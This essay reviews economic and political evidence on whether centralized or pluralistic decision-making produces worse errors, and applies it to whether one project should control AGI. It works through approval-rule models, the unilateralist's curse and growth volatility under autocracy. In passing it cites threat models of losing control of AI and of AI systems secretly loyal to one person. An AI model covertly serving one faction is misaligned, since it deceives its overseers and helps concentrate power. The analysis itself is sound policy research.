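# Evidence on Decision Errors under Centralized and Pluralistic Governance

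## What is being compared, and why it matters for control of AI

Under centralized governance, one person or a small group makes the decisions that bind everyone, and no one outside can block or replace them. Under pluralistic governance, several actors can make decisions, and they can block, criticize or replace one another. Economists, political scientists and historians have studied which mistakes each arrangement tends to produce, how long those mistakes take to be discovered, and how much damage they do in the meantime. Their evidence comes from states, firms and committees, but the question now matters for AI too, because some people who expect very powerful AI want a single careful actor to control it.

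The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any paid work more cheaply than people can. Forethought is a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Its note *An international project to develop AGI* argues for giving one project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time. A developer without rivals could slow down, or pause for months, while AI systems are speeding up their own improvement. It could ban the most dangerous uses. It could also more easily guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief would need to copy it.

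Without a monopoly, developers may race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes officials who might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. It compares several powers taking that risk at once to Russian roulette on a global scale. The paper also invokes the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone because any one actor can go ahead alone. For example, if four developers each run an independent 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 34 percent.

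Others think centralizing control of AI is more dangerous than the risks it is meant to reduce. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons makes central control of access look reasonable, but calls the instinct to centralize one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, holds that concentrated power is itself the greatest risk. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing among them, but might well prompt China to speed up, and would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose malpractice. Its best guess is that a merger would do net harm, though it stresses that this is very uncertain.

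### The single-point-of-failure objection

Much of the case against a single controller concerns what such an actor might want. A narrower objection works even if the actor is decent and careful. Engineers call a part a single point of failure when its failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can take over. Applied to AI, the objection runs:

1. Every decider errs, however able and well-meaning.
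2. Where power sits in one place, errors grow larger or are harder to correct than where several actors share it.
3. With advanced AI, no one can undo some errors.
4. So control of advanced AI should not rest with one actor.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is a claim about how institutions behave, and the "or" in it matters. A lone ruler might make no more mistakes than a parliament, and no bigger ones, but still do more damage because nobody can make the ruler stop.

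The third premise, which concerns AI, supports the objection less than it seems to. If some errors are final, a single controller who makes one gets no second chance. But rivals cannot repair a final error either, whoever makes it, and a world with many controllers has more places for one to start. The conclusion therefore follows only if many controllers would together make fewer irreversible errors than a single controller would. Defenders of centralization deny this, arguing that a single project can stop when one racing against rivals cannot. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), for example, recommends that the leaders of a US government project keep the option of abandoning the rapid pursuit of AGI if strong evidence shows that it cannot be safe, and that they set up procedures for an emergency pause. But leaders might not use the option. Forethought's 2024 note points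 out that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

### Error and intent

A decision error is a choice that turns out badly by the decider's own aims. For example, a government makes a decision error if it fixes the price of bread to feed the poor and this leaves the shops empty. Deliberately withholding food from a rebellious province is not a decision error, because the government did what it meant to do. The distinction matters because errors and harmful intentions have different remedies.

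The definition is based on results, so it counts sensible gambles that happened to fail as errors. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about a decider compared with a pattern over many decisions. Whether a decision counts as an error also depends on what the decider wanted, which is hard to know. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in office can impoverish a country for decades without making an error in this sense.

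Most writing about concentrated power and AI deals with intent. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, based largely on gut estimates. The figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Forethought's 2024 note also covers the risks of coups and of AI systems secretly loyal to one person. These are reasons to fear a single controller even if that controller never misjudged anything. The single-point-of-failure objection instead concerns a controller who has good intentions and obedient AI systems but is wrong about what to do with them.

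In practice, the two problems make each other worse. A ruler who deliberately jails critics to stay in power then makes errors that the critics would have caught.

### Four things "centralized" can mean

People who call a system centralized may be referring to any of four features: how many actors can start an action, how many can block it, who can criticize it, and who can remove the decision-maker. The first two determine which mistakes happen, with a trade-off between letting more bad projects through when starting is easy (false acceptance) and stopping more good ones when blocking is easy (false rejection). Criticism affects whether anyone notices a mistake. Removal matters most when the decision-maker has noticed a mistake but will not correct it.

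A rough placing of four cases shows that the four features do not always occur together. The first case is a personalist autocracy, in which power rests with one ruler or a tiny circle that no party, army or legislature checks. The second is an institutionalized autocracy, in which a body or a set of rules constrains the ruler. In this case, that body is a party.

| Case | Who can start an action | Who can block it | Who can criticize it | Who can remove the decider |
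|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dictatorship | The ruler | No one by right, though officials can drag their feet | Very few, at their own risk | No regular procedure; in practice a coup or revolt |
| One-party state | The party leadership | Other senior figures in the party, sometimes the army | Party members, mostly behind closed doors | The party leadership |
| Federal democracy | The national government, and each state within its own powers | Legislature, courts, states | Opposition, press, any citizen | Voters, and in some systems the legislature |
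| AI company whose chief executive has final say | The chief executive | No one inside; governments and courts outside | Staff, investors, rivals and press, often with little inside information | The controlling shareholder, who may be the chief executive |

A one-party state and a personal dictatorship look much alike in the first column but differ in the second and the last. A study that groups them together as "autocracies" will miss any effect those differences have on the quality of decisions. The federal democracy has many starters as well as many blockers, so a state government can try a foolish policy that the national government would never have approved, and only that state suffers the direct effects.

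The company in the last row has a close real counterpart in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also owns the AI developer xAI. Ahead of the stock market listing SpaceX planned for June 2026, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Musk would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman of the board, with more than 82 percent of the voting shares. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that he had 79 percent of the control with 42 percent of the equity. The gap between votes and ownership comes from a special class of shares that carry ten votes each. According to the prospectus that SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator, holders of this class elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds most of its shares. Fortune noted that only a vote of the same class can dismiss Musk from the top posts, so in effect he can be dismissed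 only with his own consent. The arrangement has no expiry date, and the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of large shareholders, objected to this in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). It wants such extra voting rights to end within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

The founders of OpenAI fell out over the same issue in 2017, according to emails OpenAI later published during its dispute with Musk. Musk proposed to appoint four directors and "unequivocally have initial control of the company", with his influence later falling to about a quarter on a board of sixteen. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the plan opened a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that Musk might choose to keep that control once the company got close. They also rejected his suggestion that their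 greatest power was their freedom to leave, writing that once a company is on track to AGI, it matters more than any individual in it. The two sides disagreed about whether a temporary concentration of power would stay temporary, though neither defended permanent one-person rule. A charter can only partly settle that question.

Even a chief executive with final say inside a company still faces rival companies and a government. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) observed in June that the leading AI companies were within a few months of one another in capability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) judges a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor it, and can step in. The note warns that these limits might not last. A chief executive with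 the first AGI could outwit the board or start ignoring it.

A single project can also spread power among its members. The international project that Forethought sketches would have a monopoly, since its members would agree to ban frontier training runs anywhere else. A simple majority would settle most questions, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, so it could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but could not make them without partners. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centers.

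### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case of centralized governance a "singleton", a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

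An agency can be a singleton however it reaches its decisions. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic with a diverse population could be one too. Bostrom even allows for a singleton that consists of a moral code everyone follows and enforces. All of these can solve global coordination problems, which is the main attraction of a singleton because it could avoid a dangerous arms race.

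Bostrom's note also contains an early form of the single-point-of-failure objection: "All the eggs are in one basket." Bostrom argues that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of better-off societies may inspire reform. None of these checks would exist in a bad singleton. He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a range of different societies within its borders to reduce the danger.

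"One actor" covers two distinct losses, that of internal checks and that of outside pressure. A dictatorship in a world of many states lacks internal checks but still faces outside pressure. A democratic singleton would have voters, courts and a press, but no other state for it to copy from or for its citizens to flee to.

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the political magazine Palladium, questions whether a single dominant power could exist at all. It argues that a power without external enemies would split into warring factions, because only outside resistance holds minds and states together. The essay relies partly on theorems about what formal systems cannot prove about themselves, but these do not show that a government must break up. Even if a hegemon's departments quarrelled, it would still have no outside rival to limit its mistakes.

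### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on the second premise. One is formal models, which start from assumptions about deciders, such as how often each one misjudges a project, and derive which arrangement does better. The derivations are sound, but they often rest on unrealistic assumptions. Models that favor many deciders usually assume that the deciders err independently, but real officials read the same reports and follow the same fashions, so their errors are correlated and adding more officials helps less.

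Country statistics can be used to compare growth, famine or war across types of regime, but regimes are not assigned at random. Poverty or a recent war can shape both the regime and the outcome. Autocracies can also more freely publish false figures. And because rulers want different things, a bad result may reflect a ruler's aims more than their mistakes.

Unlike regressions, case histories can show who knew what, when they knew it, and why they kept quiet. However, historians tend to pick catastrophes, so case histories seldom include reckless gambles by dictators that succeeded or blunders that parliaments quietly reversed within a year.

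In experiments with groups, researchers can randomly assign people to work alone or together. These experiments are less realistic, though, because volunteers usually work on puzzles with known answers for small stakes, and no one in the room can punish a person who brings bad news.

No researcher using these methods has observed a decider that had no rivals anywhere in the world. Even the most tightly run dictatorships of the twentieth century had neighbors, foreign markets and exiles. Their histories are good evidence about what happens without internal checks, but much weaker evidence about what would happen without external checks as well.

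## How approval rules decide which mistakes get through

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) presents the best-known formal model of false acceptance and false rejection. Nobody in the model is selfish, lazy or dishonest, and it compares market economies with bureaucratic ones only on how they combine people's honest misjudgments.

Good and bad projects arrive one after another, and a screener examines each one and can only approve or reject it. The screener approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a smaller probability p₂. The rate of false rejection is therefore 1 − p₁, and the rate of false acceptance is p₂.

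Sah and Stiglitz model two ways of combining two screeners, which they call a hierarchy and a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, the lower screener sends approved projects to the higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. If each approves it with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p². In a polyarchy, either screener can launch a project alone, and any project one rejects goes to the other. A project is dropped only if both reject it, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees of any size in which a minimum number of members must approve.

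Suppose each screener passes 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and half of all projects are good.

| Who must approve | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Average reviews per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 80% | 30% | 1 |
| Both of two ("hierarchy") | 64% | 9% | 1.55 |
| Either of two ("polyarchy") | 96% | 51% | 1.45 |
| Any two of three (majority) | 89.6% | 21.6% | 3 |

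Requiring a second approval cuts the share of bad projects approved from 30 percent to 9 percent, but it also rejects another 16 of every hundred good projects. If either person can approve a project alone, the second approves most of the good projects the first one missed, but more than half of all bad projects get through. A majority vote among three people approves more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single decider does, though it requires three times as many reviews.

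More elaborate arrangements can also reduce both kinds of error. If two pairs of screeners work separately, and a project passes when both members of either pair approve it, about 87 percent of good projects and 17 percent of bad ones get through. Sah and Stiglitz show in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* that enough layers of this kind would eliminate error, however fallible the individual screeners, as long as they do better than chance. The cost of all the reviewing prevents this.

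### A hierarchy here is a chain of vetoes

In this model's hierarchy, nobody at any level, including the top, can launch a project alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) point out, in a working version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, that requiring both screeners to approve gives the same results as letting either one veto. The nearest political counterpart is a legislature with two chambers, both of which must pass a bill. A dictator who needs nobody's consent is the lone decider in the first row of the table.

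So the model does not rank dictatorship against democracy. A federal democracy has chains of vetoes in its national government and something like a polyarchy among its states. Sah later argued that concentrated authority makes a society's performance more volatile, but that argument does not depend on approval rules.

For any p, the average of p² (each decider has a veto) and 1 − (1 − p)² (either can act alone) is exactly p, so a lone decider's expected results always fall halfway between those of the two-person arrangements. If reviews cost nothing and the second decider is equally skilled, one of these arrangements therefore always does at least as well as a lone decider, while the other does no better. Which one to prefer depends on the circumstances.

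Competing units set up by a central authority would behave like a polyarchy only if the authority had firmly committed itself to leaving them alone. An authority with the right to intervene will be expected to use it, and will have to gather information so that it can. Sah and Stiglitz therefore think it is misleading to argue that centralization can only add options because an authority can always create competing units, while competing units cannot so easily merge into an authority.

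### When a second chance is worth more than a second hurdle

The two-person arrangements differ only in what they do with split decisions. If both screeners like a project, it goes ahead either way, and if neither does, it dies either way. A polyarchy is better exactly when the projects that get mixed reviews are worth doing on average. Writing a for the share of projects that are good, G for the gain from a good one and L for the loss from a bad one, the condition is:

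a × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × L × p₂(1 − p₂)

When good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, this reduces to p₁ + p₂ < 1, which means a polyarchy is better if a screener is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. The screeners in the example reject 20 percent of good projects and accept 30 percent of bad ones, so with equal stakes the hierarchy is better.

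The answer depends on how much a bad project loses. The next table gives the total result from 100 good and 100 bad projects when each good one gains 1.

| Loss from each bad project | One decider | Both of two | Either of two | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 59.5 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| 1 | 50 | 55 | 45 | 68 |
| 3 | −10 | 37 | −57 | 24.8 |
| 10 | −220 | −26 | −414 | −126.4 |

The best approval rule depends on the ratio of what a bad project costs to what a good one yields. The polyarchy beats the hierarchy until that ratio reaches about three-quarters. Among all four rules, the polyarchy is best below a ratio of about a fifth, the majority of three is best between there and about two, and the requirement that both approve is best from about two to about seven. Above seven, doing nothing is better than using any of the four. A chain of three approvals would still come out ahead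 at a ratio of ten because it lets through fewer than 3 percent of bad projects, but it also rejects almost half of the good ones. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that, for committees and hierarchies, the best number of required approvals rises as the mix of projects worsens.

But when failures do little harm and successes are valuable, it is better to have several independent decision-makers, any one of whom can approve an idea. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives the example of photocopying. Almost every major office-equipment company failed to see a market for it, but Xerox saw one, and one company was enough to take the idea forward. Similarly, two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's landmark paper on pricing financial options before one of them changed its decision. If there had been only one company or one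 journal, a single mistaken rejection might have been final.

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in a still earlier version of the paper, judged the conditions that favor polyarchy to be the more plausible ones. That judgment was about economies, where most failed products hurt mainly the firm that launched them, so it applies poorly to decisions whose failures hurt everyone.

Screeners who know which system they work in will adjust their standards. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its approvals and that some of the projects reaching it are another firm's rejects, so it sets a higher bar than a bureau in a hierarchy would. This can reverse the earlier results. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, with equal stakes, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half of the projects are good. If bad projects are common enough, both systems set the bar so high that no bad project can clear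 it, and the better system is then the one that approves more good projects. If such a bar passes half of the good projects, a polyarchy approves 75 percent of them in two tries, while a hierarchy approves only 50 percent even if one of its bureaus approves everything. However, Sah and Stiglitz assume in this example that a screener's misjudgments never exceed a fixed size. If a very bad project can occasionally look excellent, some bad projects can get through however high the bar is set.

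### If screeners are alike, unequal or strategic

All the figures so far apply to screeners who err independently. Suppose that half the time both screeners rely on the same report and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge separately. Then 19.5 percent of bad projects get through when both must approve, up from 9 percent, and 40.5 percent get through when either can approve, down from 51 percent. If the screeners always rely on the same report, every arrangement in the table gives the same result as a lone decider.

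Agreement can even be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective verdicts, argues that a court whose judges may have been bribed or intimidated should distrust a unanimous vote to convict. It cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, as a court that acquitted on such a vote. A ruler's council that always agrees is in much the same position. Ten members may each have a formal veto, but if they all fear the ruler, the ruler alone decides.

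It also matters whether the screeners are equally skilled. Suppose an expert who passes 95 percent of good projects and only 5 percent of bad ones has to decide by majority vote with two of the ordinary screeners. Together they pass 94.4 percent of good projects and 11.1 percent of bad ones, which is worse on both counts than letting the expert decide alone. This is the model's strongest argument for centralization, but it requires a large gap in ability and knowing beforehand who the expert is.

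The third assumption is that people vote for what they believe. On a committee of three that must be unanimous, a member's vote matters only if the other two have approved. With the example's numbers and equal stakes, two approvals make a project about seven times as likely to be good as bad. The third member's own doubts reduce those odds by a factor of only three and a half, so the project is still twice as likely to be good as bad, and a member who reasons this way should vote yes despite the doubts. If every member does the same, they approve projects that none of them has properly judged to be good.

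Sah and Stiglitz considered strategic behavior in 1988 and found that members with error rates like those in the example would vote honestly. But in their model, each member could only follow a private judgment or do the opposite, and could not ignore it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries whose members can ignore their private judgments. They found that unanimity may produce high rates of both errors, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury grows.

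The evidence on whether people behave this way is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each one a private clue. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts, but the groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds to the theory the possibility that jurors talk before voting, or that a split jury leads to a mistrial. Under fairly general conditions, honest voting then becomes reasonable again, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Cabinets and boards usually talk before they vote, so strategic voting is probably a smaller worry for them than shared errors.

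Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, carried out the first large test of the model, using 153,457 decisions to buy stocks made by 609 American mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. Some funds had a single manager. In others, several managers either bought stocks independently or had to agree on purchases. Csaszar counted a purchase as a mistake if the stock did worse than the average of those the fund might have bought, and counted good stocks the fund had passed over as omissions. He then compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same set of stocks.

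Funds that required stricter consensus made fewer purchases, picked fewer bad stocks and missed more opportunities, as the model predicts. A fund's structure could change the balance between these two errors without changing its financial returns. But funds choose their own structure, so the pattern may exist because cautious managers prefer to work by consensus. Csaszar also had to assume consensus wherever a report named several managers without explaining how they worked together. The study is decent evidence that approval rules affect which errors an organization makes. But bad stock picks are small, frequent mistakes that a fund can reverse by selling, so the study cannot show how much approval rules matter for a decision to go to war.

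### The unilateralist's curse

The polyarchy in the table has two members. Each additional member raises the chance that somebody approves a bad project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine this problem when a single actor's decision affects everyone. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but his decision alone was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

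If each of n actors independently has a probability q of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and any of them can take it, the probability that someone does is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If five actors are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41 percent. For twenty actors, the number of countries in the paper's hypothetical example of cooling the planet by spraying particles into the air, the chance is 88 percent. Mistakes get through in this example because the most optimistic country decides for all the others, even though no country is reckless or selfish and their estimates are correct on average.

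In the fuller version of the model, q depends on how bad the step actually is compared with the spread of opinion about it. Almost nobody misjudges an obviously terrible idea, so the curse is worst for ideas that are mildly bad. It can also be serious for a disastrous step if its risks are very hard to estimate, because opinions will then vary widely. Correlated errors, which weaken a chain of vetoes, make the curse milder. If all five actors would make the same mistake together, the probability falls back to 10 percent.

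Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias, and suggest several ways of doing it. The most obvious is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. But this may not produce agreement, and it does not work if releasing information is itself the dangerous step.

Actors who cannot communicate can still correct for the curse by asking how good the step would look if everyone else had decided against it. Experienced auction bidders make a similar correction when they bid less than an item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. In the paper's example, where the true values of possible steps vary about as much as the errors in judging them, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of at least 0.54 before acting, and four should require at least 1, while a lone actor could act on any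 estimate above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the common idea that the curse is a flaw in collective action as such, because it afflicts only actors who fail to allow for it. That is correct, but it helps only if the least careful actor has understood the argument.

The remaining approach is for members to go along with the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. The group might follow an existing law, hold a vote, or even let its tallest member decide. Even an arbitrary choice of decider removes the bias toward action, which is a point in favor of centralization. In the example, it lowers the chance of a harmful step from 41 percent, when any of the five members can act alone, to 10 percent. A majority vote among the same five lowers it to below 1 percent if their errors are independent, because at least three of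 them would have to be wrong at once.

Voting works only if the losers comply. In 1974, American microbiologists stopped certain experiments on recombining DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on safety guidelines, and the pause held without a vote or a world authority. But Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations considering a geoengineering project, one of which wants to take part in the vote and intends to go ahead whatever the result. They offer arguments for excluding that nation from the vote but do not explain how anyone would stop it, which is the problem that supporters of a single controller want to solve.

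Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the world would be better if people had followed this principle in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to the documents. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession the center of its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be better remembered than failed ones, and that earlier societies suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. The historical argument is also weaker for steps that could end in catastrophe, because a record of beneficial dissent offers little reassurance when one mistake could be irreversible.

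### Power to block and power to act

Veto rules produce the opposite of the curse. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so the most pessimistic of the five decides. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a resolution, at least one will block a good resolution 41 percent of the time, while all five will let a harmful one through only once in 100,000 times. If any member could pass a resolution alone, a harmful one would pass 41 percent of the time and a good one would fail only once in 100,000 times.

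With the number and skill of deciders held fixed, spreading the power to block reduces false acceptance and increases false rejection, while spreading the power to act does the opposite. The second premise of the single-point-of-failure objection, that errors are worse when one actor holds power than when several share it, therefore depends on which power they share. When the feared mistake is a harmful step that no one can undo, the model supports giving other actors a veto over a single controller, but not having several controllers who can each take that step alone. The case for vetoes also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If the danger is already under way, a veto can block a proposal to stop it.

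## Whether concentrated authority produces more extreme results

In 1991, Sah examined how much a country's fortunes depend on the ability of the people in charge. He uses "preceptors" to mean people with great authority over a society, such as political leaders, planners and elite bureaucrats, and calls a society more centralized the fewer of them it has. All preceptors make mistakes, some more than others, and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones will do well.

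Sah compares the country to a fortune divided equally among investment managers, each picked at random from the same pool and investing independently. With one manager, the whole fortune depends on that one pick. With ten, a bad manager can lose only a tenth of it, and the others will probably make up some of the loss. The expected return is the same either way, because every manager comes from the same pool, but the possible results are less spread out with ten managers.

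A dictatorship may therefore get a ruler like Lee Kuan Yew, under whom Singapore grew rich, or one like Idi Amin, under whom Uganda grew poorer. Sah argues that human fallibility, taken by itself, makes centralized countries more volatile than decentralized ones. He does not claim that the two do equally well on average.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose that each of N deciders controls an equal share of the total, that each one's results have a standard deviation of σ (roughly, the typical distance from the average), and that the results of any two have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means they succeed and fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means they always do so together. Adding up the N individual variances and the N(N − 1) shared terms, then dividing by N², gives the variance of the overall result:

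σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The next table shows this calculation for σ = 10 percent. The last two columns assume that results follow a bell curve centered on zero and that a country draws a new set of deciders each period.

| Deciders | Correlation | Spread of the overall result | Chance of losing more than 15% in one period | Chance of at least one such loss in ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10% | 6.7% | 50% |
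| 2 | 0 | 7.1% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.4% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 100,000 |

Ten independent deciders cut the spread by more than two-thirds. If their results correlate at 0.5, most of that benefit disappears, and adding more deciders barely helps. Even a million of them could not bring the spread below 7.1 percent, the level that two independent deciders reach. If a country's hundred provincial governors all carry out the same campaign from the capital, the spread is close to what a single decider would produce.

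The formula also assumes that authority can be divided. Ten governors can run their provinces in different ways, but a country either goes to war or does not. The number of people who take part in such a decision matters only through the approval rule they use. If one province's failure can spread to all the others, as an epidemic can, having more governors who act independently may increase the danger.

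### Why a bad ruler can do lasting damage

The bell curve makes both terrible and brilliant rulers more likely under centralization, but Sah argues that over time their effects do not cancel out. He assumes that a country's future performance drops sharply once its capital, which includes skills and institutions as well as machines, falls below some threshold. In his example, a country loses its credit rating, lenders abandon projects already under way, credit stays expensive for years, and industry and banks suffer severe damage. One bad dictator can push a country below the threshold within a few periods, and able successors then have to start from there.

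In the table, a lone decider who does no worse than anyone else on average has an even chance of losing more than 15 percent at least once in ten periods. If a loss of that size were enough to cross the threshold, the centralized country would tend to fall behind even though its rulers were as able as anyone else's. This is probably the most important step in Sah's argument, because it explains how a wider spread of results leads to a worse average. It depends on the threshold being real, and on a brilliant ruler being unable to bring about an equally sudden improvement.

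### Scale and merit

Sah discusses two advantages of centralization that the model leaves out. One is economies of scale and coordination. Lenin hoped that the "whole of society would become a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners defended collective farming partly on these grounds. A single authority could decide what to grow and where to send the tractors, and the planners expected the gains to outweigh the loss of farmers' incentives.

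Sah accepts that such gains can exist. But coordination requires communication, which is itself prone to error, so beyond some point more coordination does harm. Coordination also takes time because each decision has to wait for others, and the delay does more harm when conditions are changing fast. Even large economies of scale may not save a country that has fallen below the threshold.

The other advantage is that when a great deal depends on a few people, a society has good reason to choose them carefully. China selected officials by examination for about two thousand years, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations themselves. Britain chose its small colonial civil services by similarly rigorous methods. If careful selection raises the average ability of the people in charge, a centralized country could do better overall despite a wider spread of results.

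But the improvement might have to be large. With the table's numbers, a lone decider would have to average about five percentage points better than ten deciders correlated at 0.5 to have the same chance of a 15 percent loss. Sah also doubts that selection keeps working. Once candidates understand an examination, more of them pass because they paid for coaching. The qualities a society needs in its leaders also change faster than its methods of choosing them. No one can fully foresee which qualities will matter next, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who has them.

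Selection has a further weakness when leaders choose their own successors. In related work, Sah and Joseph Stiglitz considered organizations in which good managers are better than bad ones at picking good managers. If one manager appoints people to many posts, that manager's ability affects the whole organization, so the quality of management varies more than if each manager made one appointment. When each additional good manager adds less than the one before, this wider variation also lowers the organization's expected output.

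### Growth records

Sah offered no statistical test, but Almeida and Ferreira (2002) ran one on national growth rates in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*. They found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and more from year to year within autocratic countries. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. According to the blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, the variance in their figures is 4.5 times higher for dictatorships, which makes the standard deviation a little more than twice as large. The post adds that the numbers for the Communist countries look bogus in hindsight.

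The longest record is in Carl Henrik Knutsen's *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (2018), which covers 184 countries with data going back to 1789. Knutsen classified each country as an autocracy or a democracy at the start of each decade, then calculated its average yearly growth in income per person over that decade.

| Yearly growth, averaged over a decade | Autocracies | Democracies |
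|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Tenth percentile | −1.6% | +0.1% |
| Fifth percentile | −2.7% | −0.5% |

In the worst 5 percent of autocratic decades, the economy shrank by about a quarter or more. Among the more autocratic countries, average economic growth from 1950 to 2000 ranged from a decline of nearly 2 percent a year in the Democratic Republic of Congo to a gain of nearly 6 percent in Taiwan. Among the more democratic ones, it ranged from about half a percent in Venezuela to about 5 percent in Botswana.

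These raw comparisons may partly reflect other differences, because autocracies were more common in the nineteenth century and in countries that may have been unstable for other reasons. Knutsen also used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself at other times and removes the effect of worldwide conditions in each year. He found that moving from democracy to autocracy raised the chance of a shrinking economy five years later by about 5 percentage points. The usual chance was 34 percent.

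Knutsen then tested volatility itself, measured as the standard deviation of yearly growth over the following ten years. More autocratic periods were reliably more volatile when he used a graded measure of democracy. When he used a simple division into autocracies and democracies, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. So part of the raw gap seems to come from lasting features of particular countries. He calls the evidence fairly strong, though not entirely robust, which seems right.

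*Institutions and economic volatility* (Ponczek and Mattos, 2009) reports a contrary result. The study tried to separate the effect of democracy from the effect of the risk that a government will seize property. After this adjustment, the more centralized former European colonies were no more volatile than the democratic ones. If this holds more widely, insecure property may cause some of the damage that other studies attribute to concentrated power.

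Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2017) examined booms and collapses separately in *Democracy Versus Dictatorship?*. They identified 314 episodes in 125 countries between 1950 and 2010, each beginning with a clear break in a country's growth rate. For each episode, they estimated how much richer or poorer the country ended up than if it had grown at a predicted rate, which allows for the tendency of very fast or slow growth to move back toward the average.

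Eight of the ten largest booms and nine of the ten largest collapses began under autocracies. After a typical collapse, an autocracy was about 30 percent poorer than predicted and a democracy about 23 percent. Autocracies also had somewhat larger booms, but that difference disappeared once Sen and colleagues controlled for starting income, trade, natural resources and other influences. The difference in collapses remained. It also held when they excluded the rich democracies, and when they excluded every episode in which the country changed regime.

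Sah's explanation, averaging across many decision-makers, should shrink booms as much as collapses. If democracy mainly limits collapses, as this result suggests, another cause is probably involved, such as the ability to block a ruinous policy or remove the person behind it. The raw figures from Almeida and Ferreira and from Knutsen look more symmetrical, so averaging may still contribute.

### The personalist penalty

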